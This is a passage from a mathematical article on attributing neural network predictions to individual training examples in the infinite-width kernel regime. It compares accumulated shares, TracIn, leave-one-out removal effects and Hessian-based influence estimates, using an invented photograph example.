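In terms of the eigenmodes, the weights are

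$$a(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1-e^{-\mu_jt}}{\mu_j}\,(v_j\cdot y)\,v_j .$$

Only the fraction depends on time, so $K$ needs just one eigendecomposition, which takes work proportional to $n^3$. Computing the weights of all $n$ examples at any chosen moment then takes about $n^2$ multiplications. Each further test input requires $n$ new kernel values and $n$ multiplications. With 5,000 training photographs, that is about 25 million multiplications for each new moment and 5,000 for each new test photograph, and neither requires a training run.

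*Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a software library that does this calculation. The library's function for this is slow and takes a lot of memory on the first prediction, because it decomposes $K$ and stores the result for later calls, according to its documentation page, *neural_tangents.predict.gradient_descent_mse*. In Google's *Source code for neural_tangents._src.predict* (2019), the function computes the weights at time $t$, multiplies them by the test input's kernel values and adds up the products. Leaving out the final addition gives each training example's share of the prediction.

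Novak and colleagues note that an infinitely wide network whose last layer is fully connected needs only one kernel matrix for all classes. For the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, that matrix has 50,000 rows instead of the 500,000 in a naive version. They solved for the final weights of 45,000 examples in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. Weights at intermediate times require an eigendecomposition, which takes more computation than the factorisation they used.

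Building the kernel matrix often takes the larger share of the computation. For a convolutional network that pools over image positions, the work per layer grows with the square of the number of pixels as well as the square of the number of examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so each layer takes roughly a million times the work of a fully connected layer.

### Why this division and not another?

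More than one division adds up to the same prediction. The closed form is linear in the labels, so one can also write it as $f_t(x)=\sum_i c_i(x,t)\,y_i$ and credit each example with its label times its coefficient. In the invented example, this gives the dusk photograph 0.062 of the output at step 5,000, while its accumulated share is 0.081.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, approached the choice through axioms, conditions that any reasonable set of scores should meet. They proposed six:

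- **Efficiency:** the scores of all training examples add up to the prediction.
- **Self-explanation:** an example that has no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
- **Symmetric zero:** if two examples both affect their own predictions and one has no effect on the other, the lack of effect is mutual.
- **Symmetric cycle:** multiplying the scores around a closed loop of training examples gives the same product in both directions.
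- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the test input changes the scores only a little.
- **Irreducibility:** the table of scores among any group of training examples has a determinant of at least zero.

Their theorem leaves out the efficiency axiom. It states that the other five axioms hold exactly when every score has the form $\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$, where the weight $\alpha_i$ doesn't depend on the test input and $k$ is a continuous positive-definite kernel. The cycle axiom accounts for much of this restriction. Scores of this form satisfy it because both directions around a loop multiply the same weights and kernel values. Scores that aren't based on a symmetric similarity generally don't satisfy it.

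The theorem as printed allows any real weights, but irreducibility rules out negative ones, because the determinant for a group of one example is that example's score for itself. A car with the label $-1$ usually has a negative weight. Reversing the signs of the rows with negative weights before taking the determinant fixes the problem.

The accumulated share has the required form. If the kernel is the neural tangent kernel and $K$ is invertible, efficiency determines the weights, because they must satisfy $K\alpha=f_t(X)$ on the training inputs and $a(t)$ is the only solution. If the training set contains duplicates, there are many solutions, because weight can be moved from one daylight photograph to another without changing any prediction. Integrating the residuals gives the duplicates equal weights.

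But the axioms do not choose the kernel. The division by labels passes the same tests, with the labels as weights and

$$k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\bigl(I-\exp(-Kt)\bigr)K^{-1}k(x')$$

as the kernel. The better argument for the accumulated share is that it follows the training process, adding up the pushes that gradient descent gave the prediction.

### Tracking representers

Tsai and colleagues call scores of this form generalized representers. They give several ways to find the weights, and one of these, tracking representers, amounts to a discrete version of $a(t)$. It takes a trained network and a kernel chosen by the user, and trains a kernel model by gradient descent to reproduce the network's outputs. Each time example $i$ appears in a batch, its weight changes by the step size, divided by the batch size, times the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output for that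 example. For half the squared error, that negative derivative is the residual.

As a shortcut in their experiments, they added up the loss derivatives from the original network's training run, with the true labels as targets, instead of training a second model. In the fixed-kernel regime, with the neural tangent kernel and full-batch training, this gives the exact weights up to a constant factor that depends on how the loss is written. For an ordinary network, it combines residuals from all of training with a kernel from a single moment, so the scores may not add up to the prediction.

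Their tests used small convolutional networks on four two-class problems, two with images and two with text. For a given test example, they removed the training examples with the most negative scores, up to 10% of the training set, retrained, and measured how much the prediction score rose. A larger rise means that the method had found examples that really were holding the prediction down. The table compares tracking with the kernel from the start of training, tracking with the kernel from the end, and a checkpoint method called TracInCP:

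| Average rise in prediction score | Initial kernel | Final kernel | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.18 | 3.52 | 4.20 |
| Planes and cars (CIFAR-10) | 1.35 | 3.26 | 2.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.63 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| News topics | 1.81 | 2.56 | 2.18 |

If the kernel had stayed fixed, the first two columns would be equal. They are close on digits, but on planes and cars the final kernel does more than twice as well. Accumulating the weights also helps. With the final kernel on planes and cars, tracking scores 3.26, while weights taken only from the loss derivatives at the end of training score 2.81. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the final derivatives contain little information because the loss has flattened by then.

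The tests have two weaknesses as evidence about shares. They examine only the finished network, so they don't show whether the weights at step 100 are right. Also, the text networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update, whereas the shortcut assumes plain gradient descent.

### Shares with a moving kernel

A division by examples doesn't depend on a fixed kernel. For any smooth network under gradient flow, integrating the equation for the prediction gives

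$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^t k_s(x,x_i)\,r_i(s)\,ds .$$

When the kernel changes during training, it can no longer be taken outside the integral, so an example's contribution no longer separates into a kernel value and a weight. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) restores a similar form by defining a path kernel, the neural tangent kernel integrated over the whole of training. Each example's weight is then its average residual over training, with more weight on the moments when its kernel value with the test input was large. Domingos acknowledges that these weights depend on the test input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. Each test photograph therefore needs its own list of $n$ weights, and computing that list requires the network's gradients along the whole training path.

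The integral is exact only for infinitely small steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives a version that is exact for finite steps. It holds each training gradient fixed during a step, integrates the test input's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones, and sums over the steps to get the prediction. In the fixed-kernel regime this refinement is unnecessary, because the test gradient is constant along that line.

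Optimisers other than plain gradient descent change how much each push affects the prediction. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives formulas for training on random batches with several common optimisers. With momentum, a push continues to act in later steps with exponentially decreasing strength. Adam and similar methods reweight the directions of the gradients, which changes the kernel. The formulas describe the expected prediction over random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Their proofs assume a smoothness that ReLU networks lack.

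### TracIn

TracIn is a practical method for dividing the effect of training an ordinary network among its training examples. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an idealised case in which each step uses one training example. The example's score for that step is the drop in the test loss, which is negative if the loss rises. The scores from all the steps add up to exactly the total reduction in the test loss.

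Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to split one step's change in loss among the examples in a batch. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate the change by its first-order part, which is a sum with one term per example. In a test on handwritten digits, the approximate and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978.

Even so, the calculation would require replaying the entire training run for every new test example. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers save at intervals during training. With checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$ and step sizes $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_C$, the score of example $i$ is

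$$\text{TracInCP}(i)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\eta_c\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_c)\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_c).$$

For half the squared error, each term equals $\eta_c\,r_{\text{test}}\,r_i\,k_c(x,x_i)$, where $r_{\text{test}}$ is the test label minus the prediction. This is the instantaneous influence multiplied by the test residual, because TracIn divides up the test loss rather than the prediction. Influence late in training counts for less because the prediction is nearly right by then and the test residual is small. In the invented example at step 5,000, the dusk photograph's share of the prediction is 5.3 times that of a daylight photograph, but its share of the reduction in test loss, summed over every step, is only 2.2 times as large. Tsai and colleagues removed the test residual in their comparison by tracing the output instead of the loss.

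Checkpoints don't record what happens between them. The formula assumes that each example comes up once between checkpoints, and it uses the parameters saved at the next checkpoint in place of the parameters when the example came up. Suppose that in the invented example an engineer saves the parameters only at steps 2,500 and 5,000, and lets each checkpoint represent the 2,500 steps before it. The estimated share of the dusk photograph is 0.073, close to the true 0.081. For each daylight photograph, the estimate is $-0.0005$, but the true share is 0.0153. The model had fitted the daylight photographs before the first checkpoint, so their residuals at both checkpoints are close to zero, and the estimated shares leave out nearly all of the prediction.

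*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues recommend saving more checkpoints while the loss is falling quickly. They found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one. The choice of checkpoint also affects which examples the method finds. When they looked for mislabelled photographs in CIFAR-10, more deer and frogs ranked near the top with the 30th checkpoint, and more trucks with the 150th.

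That search was their main test of the method. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and ranked all images by their influence on their own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for Hessian-based influence functions. The result is useful for cleaning data but weak evidence about shares in other predictions. For squared error, an example's influence on itself is its squared residual times its own kernel value, summed over the checkpoints, so the test mostly checks whether mislabelled images take a long time to fit.

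### Compensation by other examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that earlier methods define influence by changing the training set, while TracIn keeps the set fixed and follows the model through time. Accumulated shares also keep the training set fixed. They describe how a prediction formed during one training run, and every residual used to calculate them depends on which other examples were present.

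If one of the fifty daylight photographs had been missing, the model would have fitted the other forty-nine slightly more slowly, so their residuals would have stayed larger for longer. By step 5,000, each would have had a share of 0.0156 instead of 0.0153, and the group's total would still have been 0.764. Garima and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer tracing, because deleting one near-copy has almost no effect even when the copies together matter a great deal. Their argument is good for dividing credit among fifty photographers but poor for deciding whether the model needs all fifty photographs.

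Training examples can compensate for a removed example even if they aren't copies of it. Without the dusk photograph, the daylight photographs would have a combined share of 0.800 at step 5,000 instead of 0.764. This increase of 0.036 would offset part of the dusk photograph's share of 0.081, so removing that photograph would lower the output by only a little over half of its share.

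## What would the prediction have been at that moment without one example?

At infinite width, the closed form also gives the prediction of a model trained without a given example. For the dusk photograph, this means deleting its row and column from $K$, its label from $y$ and its entry from $k(x)$, then applying the formula to the remaining fifty photographs. The removal effect is the original prediction minus the prediction without the example, so, like a share, it is positive when the example raises the prediction. At step 5,000, the dusk photograph's removal effect is the 0.045 found earlier.

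The calculation is easy for one example, but repeating it for every example is slow. Each deletion produces a different matrix that needs its own eigendecomposition, so ranking 5,000 photographs by the effect of removing each one takes 5,000 eigendecompositions. Faster methods exist, but the simplest works only at the end of training.

### One inverse matrix for every removal

Zhang and Zhang compute removal effects for a network that has finished training with a regulariser. Its final prediction is $k(x)^{\top}By$, where $B=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Write $b_i$ for column $i$ of $B$ and $B_{ii}$ for its $i$-th diagonal entry. The final prediction without example $i$ is then

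$$f^{\setminus i}(x)=k(x)^{\top}\Bigl(B-\frac{b_i\,b_i^{\top}}{B_{ii}}\Bigr)y .$$

The subtracted matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Subtracting it turns row $i$ and column $i$ of $B$ into zeros, and the remaining entries are exactly the inverse of the smaller matrix for the other $n-1$ examples. One matrix inversion therefore replaces 5,000. Zhang and Zhang took this technique from online Gaussian process regression, where a model has to be updated as data points are added and removed.

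Multiplying out the formula splits the removal effect into two factors:

$$f(x)-f^{\setminus i}(x)=c_i(x)\,\tilde r_i,\qquad c_i(x)=\bigl[k(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr]_i,\qquad \tilde r_i=y_i-f^{\setminus i}(x_i).$$

The factor $c_i(x)$ is the coefficient of example $i$'s label in the final prediction. The factor $\tilde r_i$ is the leave-one-out residual, the label minus what a model that never saw the example would predict for it. Finding it doesn't require a second training run either, because

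$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i}{1-A_i},\qquad A_i=\bigl[K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr]_{ii}.$$

The number $A_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, is how far the model's prediction for example $i$ moves when that example's label moves by one unit. In the invented example with $\lambda=1$, the dusk photograph has a residual of 0.37 at the end of training and $A_i=0.48$, so its leave-one-out residual is 0.71. Multiplying this by its coefficient for the test photograph, 0.14, gives a removal effect of about 0.098. Deleting the photograph and solving again lowers the output by the same amount, from 0.882 to 0.784.

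### Why the shortcut fails before the end

The division by $1-A_i$ does not work at step 1,000, with $A_i$ taken from the matrix $I-\exp(-Kt)$ that maps labels to predictions at that time. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) explain why in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* by putting the missing example back with an invented label.

Start with a regularised model at the end of training. Train it without example $i$ and note its prediction $p$ for that example. Now put the example back with $p$ as its label and train again. The model already fits this label perfectly, so the extra example doesn't move the minimum, and the result is the same model. The left-out model is therefore the full model with one label altered. Predictions are linear in the labels, which gives

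$$p=\sum_{j\neq i}S_{ij}\,y_j+S_{ii}\,p,\qquad S=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

and solving for $p$ produces the division by $1-A_i$.

Suppose instead that training stops after 1,000 steps. Let $p$ be the prediction for the left-out example at step 1,000 by the model trained without it. Now suppose we put the example back with label $p$ and train for 1,000 steps from the beginning. The model initially outputs zero rather than $p$, so the example has a residual, and training on it changes the predictions for similar inputs. By step 1,000, the model differs from the one trained without the example.

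Patil and colleagues trace the failure to the kind of regularisation that early stopping provides. The weights at time $t$ satisfy

$$(K+\Lambda_t)\,a(t)=y,\qquad \Lambda_t=K\bigl(\exp(Kt)-I\bigr)^{-1},$$

which is the equation for a regularised model at the end of training with the matrix $\Lambda_t$ in place of $\lambda I$. Each eigenmode thus has a penalty of its own, $\mu_j/(e^{\mu_jt}-1)$. At step 5,000 in the invented example, the penalty is 3.6 on the dusk mode and 0.0002 on the daylight mode. Deleting an example changes $K$, and with it the penalties, but the shortcut leaves them as they were. (For linear regression in discrete steps, the penalty matrix that Patil and colleagues print needs a minus sign in its exponent and a factor of one half.)

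The resulting error can be large. At step 1,000, each daylight photograph in the invented example has a residual of 0.078. If one of them had been missing from training, its residual would have been 0.082. The shortcut accounts for only about a third of that rise because it has no term for how removing one photograph slows the whole daylight group's learning over all 1,000 steps.

### Replacing the label at every step

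Patil and colleagues repair the argument by changing the missing example's invented label at each step to match the current prediction of the model trained without it. The example's residual is then always zero, so it adds nothing to the gradient, and gradient descent on the full set of inputs exactly reproduces the run without that example. They work with linear regression, but the argument needs only a model that is linear in its parameters. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) makes the same connection for infinitely small steps, treating linear regression, fixed-kernel methods and networks in the fixed-kernel regime as special cases of one equation.

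This leads to an exact recursion. Let $\tilde r_i(s)$ be the leave-one-out residual at step $s$, the example's true label minus the left-out model's prediction for it. Compared with a run that uses the true label, the invented label cancels a push of $\tilde r_i(q)$ at every step $q$. Because training is linear, the difference between the two runs is the sum of these cancelled pushes, each reduced by the training that follows it. For a constant step size $\eta$ and no regulariser, the leave-one-out residual is

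$$\tilde r_i(s)=r_i(s)+\eta\sum_{q=0}^{s-1}\bigl[K(I-\eta K)^{s-1-q}\bigr]_{ii}\;\tilde r_i(q),\qquad \tilde r_i(0)=y_i .$$

The right-hand side contains only the ordinary residual and the leave-one-out residuals of earlier steps, so one can work forwards from the start.

Patil and colleagues write the correction as a sum of separate powers of the data matrix. Their version uses twice the step size they define at the outset, apparently because they dropped the factor of one half from the loss. The separate powers also grow very fast. In the invented example, the largest eigenvalue is 50.1, and its 200th power is too large for double-precision arithmetic. Grouping the powers as above avoids this overflow.

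Rerunning gradient descent once for each left-out example takes work proportional to $n^3s$ for $s$ steps, if the number of features is similar to the number of examples, $n$. The recursion uses one eigendecomposition and reduces this to $n^3+n^2s+ns^2$. For 5,000 examples and 5,000 steps, that is over a thousand times fewer operations. Patil and colleagues present this as a demonstration that exact shortcuts are possible. They don't present it as a method for large problems, where even one decomposition takes too much computation and training uses random batches.

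They wanted leave-one-out residuals for a different purpose, deciding when to stop training. The average squared leave-one-out residual estimates a model's error on new data. They proved that in linear regression this estimate converges to the true error along the whole path of gradient descent, as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. A popular approximation called generalised cross-validation uses the end-of-training shortcut but replaces every $A_i$ with their average. They proved that, even with the simplest random data, this approximation does not converge to the true error at almost every stopping time. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, the approximation was far from the true error, while the exact leave-one-out estimate stayed accurate.

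When Patil and colleagues leave out an example, they keep the step size for each remaining example the same. This happens automatically with a loss that sums over examples. With a loss that averages over them, deleting one of 51 photographs raises the weight of each of the others from 1/51 to 1/50, so the whole model trains about 2% faster. At step 5,000, leaving out one daylight photograph raises the output by 0.00008 if the others keep their weight and by 0.0008 if their weight rises, so most of the photograph's apparent effect in the second case comes from the faster training.

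### The reweighting effect at time $t$

The reweighting effect comes from a gentler intervention, which keeps the example and raises its weight in the loss slightly, from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$.

Since $r=y-Ka$, the vector of example weights follows $da/dt=y-Ka$. During a short interval $ds$ at time $s$, the extra emphasis on example $i$ adds $\varepsilon\,r_i(s)\,ds$ to its entry in $a$. After that, the disturbed run and the undisturbed run have the same labels, so the labels cancel from the difference $\delta$ between them, which follows $d\delta/dt=-K\delta$. By time $t$ the original disturbance has become $\exp(-K(t-s))$ times what it was. Multiplying by the kernel values of the test input and adding up over all $s$ gives

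$$\frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial w_i}=\int_0^t\bigl[k(x)^{\top}\exp(-K(t-s))\bigr]_i\;r_i(s)\,ds .$$

Without the exponential, this would be the accumulated share, $\int_0^t k_i(x)\,r_i(s)\,ds$, which counts each push in full. The reweighting effect counts only what remains at time $t$ of an extra push, after the updates from all the examples have adjusted for it. For instance, if an extra push on one daylight photograph makes the model overshoot on the other forty-nine, their updates soon pull it back.

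With a regulariser, $K+\lambda I$ replaces $K$ in the exponential. In terms of the eigenmodes, the time integral has an explicit value. For no regulariser, the reweighting effect is

$$\sum_{j,l}\bigl(k(x)\cdot v_j\bigr)\,v_{j,i}\,v_{l,i}\,\bigl(v_l\cdot y\bigr)\,\frac{e^{-\mu_lt}-e^{-\mu_jt}}{\mu_j-\mu_l},$$

where $v_{j,i}$ is the entry of eigenvector $v_j$ for example $i$, and the last fraction becomes $t\,e^{-\mu_jt}$ when the two eigenvalues are equal.

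For ordinary networks, the corresponding calculation is called unrolled differentiation, because it differentiates through every step of the training run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines it as the derivative of the parameters after $T$ steps with respect to an example's weight. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), it does not need a converged model and can account for the order of the batches. Long runs require a lot of compute and memory, since a naive implementation has to repeatedly compute and store second derivatives as the parameters change. In the fixed-kernel regime those second derivatives stay constant, so the steps reduce to one matrix exponential.

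### Removal as the same integral

The removal effect at time $t$ follows from the same reasoning. Compared with the full run, the left-out run lacks a push of size $\tilde r_i(s)$ at every moment $s$, and each missing push would have faded by the same exponential. Hence

$$f_t(x)-f_t^{\setminus i}(x)=\int_0^t\bigl[k(x)^{\top}\exp(-K(t-s))\bigr]_i\;\tilde r_i(s)\,ds .$$

This is exact, even though it describes a complete deletion rather than a small change. The removal effect differs from the reweighting effect only in that it uses the residual the example would have had if the model had never trained on it, instead of the residual it has when the model is training on it.

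Both residuals start out equal to the label, so the two effects agree early in training. Later they separate, as the dusk photograph shows:

| Dusk photograph | Step 100 | Step 5,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 100,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated share | 0.0024 | 0.081 | 0.231 | 0.381 | 0.385 |
| Removal effect | 0.0023 | 0.045 | 0.121 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Reweighting effect | 0.0023 | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.009 | 0 |

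Without a regulariser, the reweighting effect of every example on every prediction goes to zero as $t$ grows, as it does in the last column. All residuals go to zero, so the extra pushes stop, and the exponential shrinks the effect of the earlier ones to zero. The leave-one-out residual usually doesn't go to zero, because fitting the other examples doesn't require predicting the missing label exactly. Trained on the daylight photographs alone, the model outputs 0.3 for the dusk photograph, which leaves a residual of 0.7 however long training lasts. The removal effect vanishes only if the other examples make up for the missing one completely, as they do for a daylight photograph with forty-nine copies.

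A model that can fit every label will do so whatever positive weights the examples have. If the dusk photograph had a weight of 0.01 or 100, the final output for the test photograph would still be 1.0. It drops to 0.8 only when the weight is exactly zero. A plot of the final prediction against the weight is therefore a flat line with a jump at zero, and the slope at a weight of 1 gives no information about the jump. At any finite time the curve is smooth, but it gets very steep near zero, because a photograph with a weight of 0.01 takes about a hundred times as long to learn as one with a weight of 1.

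### The error of the Hessian-based estimate

The Hessian-based influence function estimates the effect of deleting an example by taking the slope of the final prediction at full weight and extending it in a straight line to a weight of zero. With a regulariser, the final prediction changes without a jump as the weight falls to zero, and the error of this estimate can be calculated exactly. As $t$ grows, the reweighting effect approaches $c_i(x)\,r_i$ and the removal effect approaches $c_i(x)\,\tilde r_i$. Zhang and Zhang show that at infinite width the Hessian-based estimate for the test loss becomes $c_i(x)\,r_i$ times the test residual, so it contains the reweighting effect and not the removal effect. Since $r_i=(1-A_i)\,\tilde r_i$, the corresponding estimate for the prediction misses exactly the fraction $A_i$ of the true change.

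The eigenmodes show how large that fraction is:

$$A_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_{j,i}^2\,\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu_{\min}}{\mu_{\min}+\lambda}.$$

The squares $v_{j,i}^2$ add up to 1, so $A_i$ is a weighted average and can't be smaller than its smallest term. Zhang and Zhang turn this into a theorem about the test loss. Let $\mathcal I$ be the true change in the test loss when example $i$ is missing, and $\hat{\mathcal I}$ the Hessian-based estimate. Then

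$$\bigl|\mathcal I-\hat{\mathcal I}\bigr|\;\ge\;\frac{\mu_{\min}}{\mu_{\min}+\lambda}\,\bigl|\mathcal I\bigr|-\tfrac12\bigl(f(x)-f^{\setminus i}(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the fraction approaches 1, and the estimate captures none of the effect. This gives a reason for the poor estimates that Basu, Pope and Feizi found in networks with little regularisation. To test the bound, Zhang and Zhang varied $\lambda$ from 1/16 to 16 on two datasets, handwritten sevens and nines, and cars and planes. They compared the bound with the average error of the Hessian-based estimate and report that it reflects the estimate's performance well.

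The bound is uninformative when the training set contains near-copies, because $\mu_{\min}$ is then close to zero. In the invented example, $\mu_{\min}$ is exactly zero for every $\lambda$. The actual errors depend heavily on the photograph. With $\lambda=1$, the Hessian-based estimate misses 48% of the dusk photograph's effect on the prediction and 2% of a daylight photograph's. A single label among fifty copies barely changes the model's prediction for its own photograph, so its $A_i$ is small.

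Zhang and Zhang prove a version of this for data that fall into tight clusters, showing that the upper bound on the relative error for each training example shrinks as its cluster gains examples. The theorem requires strong regularisation. Even for clusters with a radius of 0.001, the value they use in a simulation, $\lambda$ has to exceed about 7% of the largest eigenvalue of $K$. But their measurements on both image datasets show the same pattern, with larger errors in sparse regions of the data, and they report that it also holds for small $\lambda$. The estimate is therefore worst for isolated examples, whose removal often has a large effect because there are no similar examples to take their place.

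Their explanation of the error also relies on an approximation that can fail. The change in test loss has one part proportional to the test residual and another equal to half the squared change in the prediction. They drop the second part, arguing that $c_i(x)$ is usually well below 1. But only the first part shrinks when the model predicts the test label well. For the dusk photograph with $\lambda=1$ and a test label of $+1$, the second part makes up 29% of the change in test loss. The Hessian-based estimate also omits it and gives 0.006, while the true change is 0.016.

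All of this concerns the end of training. Zhang and Zhang also use the closed form to follow the most influential images during training, but they don't explain how they computed removal effects at intermediate times. Applying the closed form to each reduced training set would give exact values but require thousands of decompositions. Putting the time-dependent matrix into the end-of-training shortcut would be fast but give wrong values. Not knowing which calculation they used makes their results on changing influence harder to interpret.

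### Removing many examples at once

Requests to delete data, such as those from people who withdraw their consent, can involve many examples. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, adapt the Hessian-based method to deletions of many examples and to networks of any width. They start from the problem of the Hessian's size: it has one row for every parameter, so it can't be written down at infinite width.

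If the model is linear in its parameters and the regulariser penalises distance from the starting point, deleting data can move the final parameters only along the gradients of the training examples. The method therefore needs to find only one number per training example (or one per example and class), the change in its weight $a_i$, rather than a change in every parameter. The weights of the deleted examples drop to zero, so the method solves only for the changes in the remaining examples' weights. The size of the system of equations is therefore set by the retained data, and it shrinks as more data is deleted.

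One of their tests used a linearised network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on 2,000 handwritten digits. The network has about 2.9 million parameters, while the dual system has at most 20,000 unknowns. When they deleted between 10% and 90% of the data, the dual method was generally faster than the original method and matched retraining about as closely. The advantage disappears when the dataset is large compared with the model, because the dual method has to store a kernel matrix for all examples and classes.

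The dual system contains only kernel values, so the infinite-width kernel can be used in it directly. Sun and Valaee tried this on two infinitely wide networks: a fully connected one trained with cross-entropy loss on 10,000 digits in ten classes, and a convolutional one trained with squared error on 1,000 photographs of planes and cars. They deleted a random half of each class, retrained on the rest, and compared the estimated changes in the predictions at ten test images with the actual changes. The plotted estimates lie close to the actual changes for both networks.

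For the outputs of the convolutional network, the agreement follows from algebra, even though removing half the data is a far larger change than the small reweighting behind the original formula. Sun and Valaee remove the deleted examples from the Hessian as well as from the gradient. With squared error and a linear model, the loss on the retained data is exactly quadratic, so one Newton step using that loss's Hessian reaches its minimum. The cross-entropy network is the real test of the approximation, but it was evaluated on only ten test images.

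They suggest that one may keep the full Hessian when the deleted fraction is small. But $A_i$ has to be small, and Zhang and Zhang's analysis shows that a small fraction isn't enough. The dusk photograph is one of 51, or 2% of the data, and keeping it in the Hessian causes the whole 48% error.

Like the original formula, the dual method needs a model trained to convergence, as Sun and Valaee state, so it can't show how a deletion would change the prediction at step 1,000. Their theorem also requires a regulariser and linearly independent gradients, which excludes exact duplicates, and for ordinary networks the accuracy depends on the strength of the regulariser. For a single group of deleted examples and squared error at infinite width, one eigendecomposition of the kernel matrix for the retained data gives the exact prediction without those examples at every step.

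## Why do the most influential examples change during training?

Every measure of influence at infinite width combines kernel values, which stay fixed, with residuals, which don't. Any change in the ranking of the training examples for a given test input therefore has to come from the residuals. Example $i$'s instantaneous influence is

$$k_i(x)\,r_i(t),\qquad r_i(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-\mu_jt}\,(v_j\cdot y)\,v_{j,i}.$$

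At the start, each example's residual equals its label. If all labels are $+1$ or $-1$, the residuals are all the same size, and the examples most similar to the test input have the most influence. The choice of measure hardly matters this early, because after a very short time $t$, an example's accumulated share, removal effect and reweighting effect are all about $t\,k_i(x)\,y_i$.

Later, the parts of the residuals that lie in fast eigenmodes disappear and the parts in slow eigenmodes remain. An example that the fast modes fit stops contributing, however similar it is to the test input, while one left to the slow modes goes on pushing. Example $i$ overtakes example $l$ in instantaneous influence when

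$$\frac{|r_i(t)|}{|r_l(t)|}>\frac{|k_l(x)|}{|k_i(x)|}.$$

If $l$ is 10% more similar to the test input than $i$, their order switches once $i$'s residual is more than 10% larger than $l$'s. The order by accumulated share usually switches later, because that share includes the early period when the residuals were nearly equal.

If the labels lie entirely in one eigenmode, or in several with the same eigenvalue, all residuals shrink by the same factor, so the rankings by instantaneous influence and by share do not change during training.

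### Two examples are too few

The smallest training set one might try has two examples with labels of $\pm1$. Each example has a kernel value of 1 with itself and $\rho$ with the other. The kernel matrix has two eigenmodes, one with eigenvalue $1+\rho$ in which the examples move together, and one with eigenvalue $1-\rho$ in which they move in opposite directions. The labels lie entirely in the first mode if they agree and entirely in the second if they disagree. Either way, the residuals stay equal in size, so the ratio of the shares is always $|k_1(x)|/|k_2(x)|$ and the ranking by share never changes. A short calculation gives the same result for removal effects on the prediction.

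The label pattern does affect how long learning takes. With $\rho=0.8$, the eigenvalue is 1.8 for matching labels and 0.2 for opposite ones, so the network takes nine times as long to learn that two similar inputs have different labels. Its parameters also have to move further. In the fixed-kernel regime, the total distance is $\sqrt{y^{\top}K^{-1}y}$, which is 1.05 for matching labels and 3.16 for opposite ones. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a related result for randomly initialised two-layer networks of finite width. To give two nearby inputs different outputs, the weights must move at least a distance roughly proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the distance between the inputs.

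A ranking by share can therefore change only if there are more than two examples, or if the two examples have different self-values or labels of different sizes.

### Which examples keep their residuals?

In real datasets, the eigenmodes differ greatly in speed. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits, using a network 10,000 neurons wide to approximate the infinite-width kernel. The largest was 0.0457 and the next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the fastest mode was about 42 times as fast as the next. The fastest mode was nearly constant across the digits, so a network with this kernel first learns what all the examples have in common.

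Li and colleagues measured the spectrum of an ordinary network with about 270,000 parameters on 10,000 photographs of planes and cars. They used the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the network's output gradients at the training inputs. Only 10 to 20 of its singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are the squares of these singular values, so nearly all of the 10,000 eigenmodes had less than a hundredth of the fastest mode's speed. The spectrum looked similar before and after training.

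How fast an example loses its residual also depends on how the labels are spread over these modes. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved that the training error of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network closely follows the decay of the labels' components in the eigenmodes. The paper also computed these components for two classes of handwritten digits and two classes of CIFAR photographs. The true labels lay mostly in the modes with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the modes, so gradient descent fitted the true labels much faster. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gives the same explanation for why networks fit correct labels before false ones.

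These comparisons are between whole sets of labels. To see what happens to a few wrong labels in a mostly correct set, one can use the linearity of the closed form. Let $\tilde y$ be the correct labels. The residuals are then

$$r(t)=\exp(-Kt)\,\tilde y+\exp(-Kt)\,(y-\tilde y).$$

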